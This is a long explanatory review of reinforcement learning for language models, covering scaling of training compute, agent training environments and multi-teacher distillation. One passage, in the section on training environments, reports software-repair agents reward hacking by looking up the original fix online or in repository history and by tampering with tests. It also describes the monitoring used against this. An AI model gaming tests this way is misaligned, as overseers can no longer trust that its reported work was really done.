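If reinforcement learning mainly selects among existing abilities, it might need to change little in the network. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for changes in attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They estimated which heads affected the output on a task, and compared the base model with checkpoints from every 100 training steps.

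In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions activated many new attention heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed active to the end. GRPO activated few new heads. Their number rose and fell with the reward, and only a small set remained active. The paper interprets this as a search for small, targeted edits to abilities the model already has, and cites Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) in support.

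The researchers also took heads that GRPO had brought into use after 100 steps on GSM8K and changed their strength in the base model without training it. Making them 30% stronger raised the MATH score from 56 to 60 but lowered the AIME and AMC scores. Halving their strength raised MATH to 63 but cut AIME from 13.3% to 3.3%, a difference of only three problems. Because both changes raised the MATH score, the heads' role there is unclear.

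A small change in the network would fit the selection view but wouldn't prove it, because a small change can also have a large effect on success. In the 20-step example, modestly improving one habit that the model uses at every step would turn a one-in-a-million success into a common one. The chess experiments are also evidence against the simplest version of the selection view, because uniformly sharpening the old move probabilities reproduced the trained model's choices only moderately well.

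### When each view holds

The selection view fits best where the base model already solves a problem at least once in a few hundred attempts, as it does for most of the contest mathematics in open research. The discovery view has good support where the starting model fails almost every time but training gives partial credit or includes shorter chains of the same kind. When training offered neither, a right-or-wrong reward gave the model nothing to learn from.

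The best evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new abilities comes from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented tasks, so it does not show how often this happened in commercial models. The crossing curves in Yue et al. do not settle the question for R1-Zero either. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 450 in the longest run Yue et al. did themselves, and it started from a base model about 20 times the size of the largest one they tested.

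For someone who wants one answer, the distinction hardly matters. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average to solve it, while one that solves it 90% of the time needs about 1.1. Coverage matters more when a program can check the results, as with software tests or formal proofs, because a developer can then generate hundreds of attempts and keep one that passes. It also matters for further reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to reinforce, so a developer planning more training of this kind has a reason to track pass@256 even if users see only the first answer.

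## How do gains depend on training compute and longer reasoning?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by making answers of a given length more accurate, or by teaching the model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. The developer pays for training once, but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

### o1's two curves

OpenAI published two charts with o1, one plotting its AIME accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against compute per answer. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points on each lie close to a straight line, so accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of compute.

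Toby Ord of the University of Oxford read the values off these charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). By his reading, each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, more training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. That is about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in training compute and about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute per answer.

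The charts may not fully separate the effects of training compute and longer reasoning. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, part of the rise on the training chart came from longer reasoning.

### Splitting the gain

A cleaner comparison needs a reasoning model, the model it started from, and scores at several answer lengths. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) uses data that the research organization Epoch AI collected on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ord assumed this model started from the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5.

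Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below it. That gap is the gain at a fixed answer length. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers. The table gives both gains in percentage points. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain with longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
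|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. They compared the older model to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking mode turned off. Even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from length. Ord's method corrects for this, although he has to extrapolate his line to answers shorter than any that Sonnet 3.7 wrote. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two versions, the true effect of reinforcement learning at a fixed length is even smaller.

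The cause of the larger share is less clear. Suppose a model scores 40% before training whether its answers are short or long, and after training it scores 46% with short answers and 74% with long ones. The last 28 points then require both training and length. Checking for this would mean making the older model write 30 times as much and seeing whether it improved. DeepSeek's failed early runs suggest that length alone doesn't help, since those models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning made long reasoning productive. His split is therefore more useful for understanding who pays for the gain, and how often, than for understanding what caused it.

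### Ten thousand for a hundred

Each tenfold increase in training compute improves o1's performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in compute per answer. Ord concludes that training therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute per answer would take about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

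His own readings can be used to check the estimate of 10,000. Accuracy on o1's chart rises 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. On a chart from the launch of o3, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for going from 20% to 80%. Both calculations assume a straight line, but the full curve is probably S-shaped because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in a straight line along such a curve, and repeating the calculations with them gives about 11,000 for o1's chart and 4,500 for o3's. The estimate is therefore reliable only as an order of magnitude.

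Ord also compared successive models. In OpenAI's charts of score against answer length, o3 matches o1's score with about a third as many tokens. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so this result fits Ord's rule. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but Ord does not know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so that comparison can't test the rule.

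All the training curves come from one company and one contest. Ord argues that other companies probably do no better, because their models score about as well as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, since similar scores can come from different mixtures of pretraining, reinforcement learning and answer length. His rule also describes what happens when a company scales up much the same recipe, so a better algorithm or base model could change the slope.

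### One bit per answer

Ord thinks the poor return on training compute fits with how little information a reward carries. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, while a right-or-wrong reward gives one number for a whole rollout. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in that number is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. If each token of ordinary text supplied just one bit, a text of 10,000 tokens would supply 10,000. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. Longer reasoning makes the ratio worse, because the reward stays the same while the rollout costs more.

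The argument is based on the number of bits and doesn't account for how useful they are. Much of what a network learns from a page of text concerns names, wording and facts that are irrelevant to solving a problem, whereas a reward directly concerns the result developers want. A pretrained model may also need very little information. Picking one of 1,000 habits it already has takes about 10 bits, though getting those bits takes more than 10 rollouts because chance affects which rollouts succeed.

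R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored rollouts, for example, supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than 700 kilobytes, yet its AIME score rose by 62 points. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from so little information alone, but the information could change how it used what it had learned in pretraining. Partial credit, rubrics and scores for individual steps carry more than one bit per rollout.

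### A curve with a ceiling

Company charts don't show what would happen with a different recipe. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Most used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from examples of reasoning. They trained it on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 of them. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each held-out problem. The average accuracy followed

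R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the training compute and R₀ the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. At three times C_mid, for example, a run with B = 2 has made 90% of its gain and a run with B = 1 has made 75%.

| Setup | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
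|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch of 768 rollouts, answers up to 14,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch of 2,048 rollouts | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

Allowing longer answers raised the accuracy that training would eventually reach but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, at 16,000 GPU-hours the standard run had made 97% of its eventual gain and the long-answer run only 66%. Assuming both started at an accuracy of 0.40, the long-answer run would have overtaken the standard run at about 28,000 GPU-hours. A developer who stopped both runs before then would have chosen the length limit with the lower eventual accuracy. This result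 also connects the two effects in Ord's split, because extra training kept improving accuracy for longer when the model could reason at greater length.

The larger model was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning, although it had used more in pretraining. This supports the reply to Ord that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the model being trained.

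### Ceiling or speed?

Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO and changed one thing at a time. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing the mismatch between the sampling and training software. Replacing DAPO's loss function with CISPO or GSPO also raised it considerably. Smaller improvements came from leaving out questions whose rollouts all had the same reward, and from permanently dropping questions once the model answered them correctly in at least 90% of its attempts. The method of normalizing advantages made little difference.

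They combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed the choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, every version had the same ceiling to within 0.02 and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO's loss, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

The same change in precision made a nine-point difference in one experiment and almost none in another, probably because several parts of the recipe protect against the same numerical errors, and the others are enough when one is missing. This protection was incomplete, however, because the larger model did get worse without the precise arithmetic. Whether a choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the model and the rest of the recipe.

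PipelineRL is an asynchronous method that sends new weights to the sampler even in the middle of an answer. It clearly sped up training, but Khatri and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it changed the performance ceiling. In the main text, they report about the same ceiling as with the usual method, while in an appendix they count PipelineRL among the few choices that change it.

### How hard was the prediction?

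For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. Accuracy stayed close to the prediction. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse on the same data. It predicted a ceiling of 100% accuracy, although accuracy was leveling off near 65%.

However, little gain was left to predict. By the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000, a difference of at most three percentage points in its score. The test on the larger model was somewhat harder. They fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000, which took the model from about 90% to 98% of its gain. These tests are good evidence that the curve levels off at the ceiling given by the formula, but they don't show that a short run can predict one a hundred times as long.

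Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) attempted predictions over that distance in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, though they studied two video games rather than language models. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, but a chess-style rating, based on which of two agents scored higher, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The best model size grew about 2.7-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

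### A straight line or an S-curve?

The alternative to an S-curve is the log-linear law that scores in the chess experiments followed before they leveled off,

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

which is a straight line with slope b when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

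Up to step 200 the two curves were almost identical. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for mathematics benchmarks held up well, but those for programming and planning were much less reliable.

A ceiling is also hard to estimate before a run has leveled off. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours but 38.0% with compute measured in steps.

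The slopes also varied. On the 2024 AIME, the fitted lines rise by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute for the mathematics run and 22 for the mixed run. Ord's readings for OpenAI's models, 15.5 and 16.5, fall between them. The size of this difference is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind, but it suggests that the choice of training problems can change how much extra training is needed to match the gain from longer answers.

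Cheng and colleagues derive both laws from a simple model in which the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. When training mainly shifts probability toward strategies that work, either law approximates the resulting curve over a limited range. The proof covers only a single training problem, so it helps explain why both laws fit the data but not how reliably they extrapolate.

### More compute and wider coverage

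The same study measured coverage with 1,024 attempts per problem. BoxNet is a reasoning puzzle that the base model rarely solves, and CodeContests is a set of programming-contest problems. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Pass@1: base | Mathematics | Mixed | Pass@1024: base | Mathematics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 31.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
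| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, but coverage rose on some and fell on others. The AIME changes are too small to interpret. The mathematics run lost two problems on AIME 2024 and gained two on AIME 2025, and three of those four changes depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The BoxNet gain is much larger and fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning increases coverage mainly where the base model rarely succeeds.

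Cheng and colleagues also sampled 16 answers per question from each model and used a language model to sort them by strategy. After mathematics training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

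Some scores fell with more training on mathematics. The score for following instructions dropped from 66.2% to 59.6%, and the score for calling software tools in a required format dropped from 30.9% to 22.7%.

### Dividing a sampling budget

Results also depend on how developers divide the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured a budget in rollouts:

C = P · n · M

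where P is the number of problems per step, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of steps. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One set of problems was easy, with starting success rates of 30–60%, and another was hard, with rates of at most 6.25%.

Small groups of rollouts gave quick early progress and then leveled off. The best group size rose with the compute budget, up to about 512 on the easy set and a lower number on the hard set. Many of the hard problems gave almost no correct answers even with large groups, so it was better to use small groups and make more updates on the problems that did give some. Large groups do make a rare correct answer more likely to appear. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 has an 8% chance of containing one, and a group of 512 has a 99% chance.

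The best group size (n) also depended on the goal. On hard problems, large groups mostly raised the chance that at least one of four answers was correct, while on easy problems they mostly raised the chance that all four were.

Large groups also reduced interference, in which an update that helps with one problem hurts performance on another. Some problems in the easy set ended training with success rates near zero, although the model had initially solved them at least 30% of the time. With more rollouts per problem, progress was more even.

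Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed. The *IsoCompute* experiments went up to 2,048. They also showed that extra compute can't make up for a lack of problems. When the training set had 500 problems instead of 6,000, raising the number of rollouts per problem from 256 to 512 led to overfitting.

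### How far can spending grow?

Reinforcement learning initially used a small share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company was by then using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

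This changes how much further growth costs. In Ord's example, if reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected room for one more cheap tenfold increase. A month later, he allowed for a cheap increase of 10 or 100 times.

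Ord also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could afford. This estimate is much less certain than his reading of o1's curves. He starts with a hundredfold increase in pretraining and converts it into a thousandfold increase in compute per answer, using earlier estimates, one of them from board games. He then doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives a million.

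The ScaleRL curves give a different reason to doubt such a projection. With the model and the problems fixed, accuracy leveled off within 100,000 GPU-hours, so a million times as much compute would have improved it very little. The ceiling rose when Khatri and colleagues used a larger model or allowed longer answers, both of which also require more compute per answer.

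## Did the gains extend to long tasks with tools?

Most of the studies so far trained models to write a single answer. Much useful work takes many steps, each depending on the result of the last, and skill at contest mathematics does not guarantee skill at such work. R1-Zero scored far higher than DeepSeek-V3 on AIME but only slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning directly to long tasks. The open reports that measure its effect separately show gains, but much smaller than R1-Zero's in mathematics.

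### Training in an environment

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools. It trains in an environment made up of a task, tools and a grader. The model writes reasoning and a command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, text length or time. The grader scores the result only after this process ends.

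Software repair is the best-documented case. The tasks start from bugs that developers have already fixed. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that fails to preserve single quotes in TODO comments. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a process that could turn such a bug into a training task.

The process packages the repository as it stood before the fix, along with everything needed to run it. The model receives the bug report and two tools, one for shell commands and one for replacing text in files. It might search for the code that reads the comments, change a line, run the program, and change another line if the quotes are still missing.

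When the model stops, the grader restores any test files the model changed and adds tests the model has not seen, which came with the developers' fix. To earn credit, the model's repair must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. It must also pass the tests that passed both before and after that fix, which check that the repair hasn't broken something else.

Few bugs can be turned into usable tasks. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on GitHub. About 4.87 million met its first conditions, including a linked bug report and changes to both code and tests, and 265,617 of those passed the remaining checks. Many failed because the software would not build, no test went from failing to passing, or the tests gave different results when repeated. Microsoft AI also had an agent rewrite vague reports such as "fix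 things", because otherwise the model would have to guess what the hidden tests require.

Hidden tests did not stop reward hacking. Agents searched the internet for the original fix, looked for it in the repository's stored history, and tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and used a language model to monitor rollouts. It acknowledges some tricks are still hard to block, such as altering the testing software.

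### One score for hundreds of steps

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of one million rollouts from one day of a production training run. Here, a turn is one round in which the model writes and, if it calls a tool, reads the result.

| Type of task | Median duration (minutes) | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 1 |
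| Mathematics and science | 7 | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 | 1 |
| Web research | 51 | 89 |
| Web development | 58 | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 | 249 |

Like GRPO, Microsoft AI's method gives the same credit to every token the model writes in a rollout, regardless of the number of turns. A wasted search in turn 12 therefore gets the same credit as the decisive edit in turn 200.

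Averaging over many rollouts can still show which choices helped, but the number needed grows quickly as the effect of each choice shrinks. Suppose opening a particular file first raises the chance of success only from 50% to 52%, because hundreds of later choices matter too. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 5,000 rollouts with each option. If the choice raised the chance from 30% to 70%, about 11 with each would be enough. Training is more efficient than this comparison suggests, since similar choices recur across tasks, but the signal for any one step is still weak.

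Success is also rarer on long tasks, as in the earlier 20-step example. If each turn carries an independent 1% risk of a fatal mistake, a 249-turn task succeeds only 8% of the time, compared with 78% if the risk is 0.1%. A weak model may therefore fail every rollout in a group and get no training signal.

Partial credit helps with this second problem. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (2026), Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used a rubric reward equal to the share of essential steps completed. In one sample rollout about billing tickets and customer satisfaction, the agent used the right tool to find the tickets, then looked for the satisfaction data in a tool for stock prices. A reward based only on the final answer would give that rollout zero. Under the rubric, an agent that completes three of five essential steps gets 0.6, so GRPO can still rank failed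 attempts.

### The same model before and after

Wei and colleagues trained a model on software repair without running any software. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and asked for a patch in a single answer. The reward was −1 for an unreadable patch and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the patch's text resembled that of the developers' patch. They ran GRPO for 1,600 steps. They trained another copy of Llama by SFT on worked solutions to problems from the same source, along with other data.

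The table shows how the models did on SWE-bench Verified when the researchers told them which files to repair and allowed one attempt.

| Model | Readable patches (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| After SFT | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.6 | 34.8 |

Most of the 29-point gain over the original Llama model probably came from learning the format. That model's few readable patches solved their problems 44% of the time, compared with 36% after reinforcement learning, although those few may have been for easier problems. The reinforcement-learning model's lead over the SFT model, a fairer comparison, is 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 problems. The difference between two single runs on that many problems has a standard error of about three points, so even this lead is somewhat uncertain.

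Wei and colleagues also report a score of 41.0%, but for a system that generates 500 patches per problem and uses tests to help pick one. With 20 patches, it scored 33.6%. *SWE-RL* also doesn't show what happens when a model learns from the results of its own actions, because the model never ran anything during training.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to isolating how much reinforcement learning improves a full agent. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi trained it in about 120,000 programming environments, with tools for running commands, editing files and finishing the task. The model scored 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning, and the best specialist trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.2%, a gain of 6.4 points, or 32 problems.

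The earlier stages contributed much more, although the tests differ. The base model scored 30.8% on a SWE-bench repair test that used a fixed procedure and three worked examples. Some of the rise from there to 67.8% comes from replacing that procedure with an agent that chose its own steps. Some may also come indirectly from reinforcement learning, because Xiaomi took the SFT answers from its own specialized models. If those models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, the 6.4 points understate its total contribution. The same problem arises with R1's second round of SFT.

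At Scale AI, Dumitru and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tool-use tasks and tested it on MCP Atlas, which requires an agent to choose among databases, calendars, email and other services. The share of tasks on which it scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Before training, the model often kept calling tools until it reached the limit. Afterwards it usually ended the task itself, and this change may account for much of the gain. Scale AI, which sells such training data, built the tasks to match this kind of test, so the result is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

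Other reports do not isolate the gain from reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives figures for Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. The base model scored 28.2% on the fixed-procedure repair test, and the later K2-Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified. We can't separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning from these scores because the tests differ and there is no intermediate score.

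*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for specialists in several domains, but its account of the training doesn't include scores from before and after. DeepSeek had also added agent data during mid-training, so the models had already learned something about agent tasks before reinforcement learning began. Microsoft AI plots SWE-bench Verified scores during its agent training, but that run mixed software tasks with mathematics, science and contest programming, so we can't tell from the curve how much the software tasks contributed.

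The companies with the strongest closed models publish no breakdown of this kind, so rising agent scores cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. A higher score may come from better pretraining, agent data in mid-training, imitation of another model, reinforcement learning, more computation per task or the software around the model. For example, Wei and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified with one agent program and 38.8% with another.

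### Specialists merged into one model

When developers train one model on everything, improving one skill often damages another. In 2026 several developers adopted a recipe that trains the skills separately and then combines them. According to Lambert, MiMo-V2-Flash introduced it, and DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it.

The recipe starts with a general round of SFT. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train specialists, each in one domain, such as mathematics, programming or web search, with rewards suited to that domain. Finally, the specialists serve as teachers for a single student model, in a stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself.

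In that stage, the student attempts a task and the program sends the rollout to the teacher for that domain. The teacher does not write an answer of its own. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point. In Xiaomi's version, the advantage of token t is

A_t = log[ π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ] + α A_outcome

where A_outcome is an ordinary advantage based on the final result, and α sets its weight. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the first term is +1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the term is −2.3. Each token gets its own signal, which eases the problem of assigning credit over hundreds of steps. The signal measures agreement with the teacher, though, so it can only be as good as the teacher's judgment of that situation.

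A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate. If the student gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first term is +0.59 or −1.61, depending on which token the student samples. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which takes much more computation. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, and this kind of distillation entirely replaced the stage in which it had previously applied reinforcement learning to a mixture of tasks.

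*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a variant with four teachers. It compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped together. It weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities, whereas DeepSeek uses the student's. The difference matters when the teacher favors a token the student almost never writes. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and the teacher gives one of them 50% while the student gives it 0.1%, the *Micius-Flash* weighting pushes the student toward that token about 70 times as strongly as DeepSeek's.

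Xiaomi published scores, in percent, from before and after merging. The middle column gives the best teacher for each test and how it was trained. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and BrowseComp consists of questions that require difficult web searches.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (reinforcement learning) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 (reinforcement learning) | 83.2 |
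| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 (reinforcement learning) | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 (reinforcement learning) | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student kept most of the gain in software repair and slightly surpassed its teachers in mathematics, contest programming and customer service. But it gained only about a third of the search teacher's lead, and its creative writing got worse. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too strong. The best search teacher was trained with SFT, so reinforcement learning did not produce the best specialist for every long task.

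There is little evidence on which part of the recipe matters. Xiaomi compared the full method with a version that omits A_outcome and with reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, but only on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, neither of which involves long tasks with tools. DeepSeek says that merging this way avoids the losses common when developers average the specialists' weights or apply reinforcement learning to a mixture of tasks, but its description of the method includes no direct comparison.

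Developers also differ in how they merge specialist models. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that every version of the method requires choosing which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when teachers conflict. Microsoft AI trained three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for agent work, and one for helpfulness and safety. According to the newsletter Agentic AI, the company then combined them by supervised distillation and finished with another run of reinforcement learning.

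### Do the skills carry over?

Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a co-author of the tool-use experiment, doubts that training in one environment improves every kind of work. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalization happens, "but there are fundamental limitations." If training did generalize that widely, developers would need far fewer environments. Scale AI builds environments for other companies, so it benefits if each new kind of work needs its own.

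Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, is more hopeful. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked him and two other researchers what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge answered that models might excel at everything developers put into a benchmark or environment but still fail in the real world. He considers that unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent in practice.

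John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this gap was a plausible obstacle. He added that progress could stall wherever a model has poor judgment or cannot check its own work well enough. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten worried more broadly that current networks trained with reinforcement learning may fall far short of the best possible learner. These are informed opinions about the future, and all three men had been asked for reasons to doubt.

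The experimental evidence is mixed. The Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained only on software repair also improved on other tests, including CRUXEval, which measures how well a model can work out a program's input or output.

| Benchmark | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, required answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, other format also accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
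| CRUXEval, finding the input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, finding the output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The apparent gain in mathematics falls from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the grader accepts a second answer format. The gains on CRUXEval are large, but SFT also achieved most of them. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that training on one task did not damage the model's other skills.

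Xiaomi and Microsoft AI disagree about whether training on agent tasks helps with mathematics. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning in programming environments also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Microsoft AI found that training on agent tasks neither helped nor hurt performance on science and mathematics problems, but training on those problems helped with software and tool use. The results may differ because Microsoft AI trained on both kinds of task together, which could have left little for agent tasks to add in mathematics.

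Training on both mathematics and tool use may also explain why mathematics helped Microsoft AI's agents. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that a model trained only on mathematics got worse at calling tools in the required format. A model also trained with tools is less likely to lose that skill, so any improvement in its reasoning can improve its results on agent tasks.

Agents may still need new training for a new kind of work. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* presents Excel as a test of whether a coding agent's abilities would transfer to office work, but the company trained the agent further in an Excel environment before using it there. Good results after that training cannot show how much the agent had carried over from programming.
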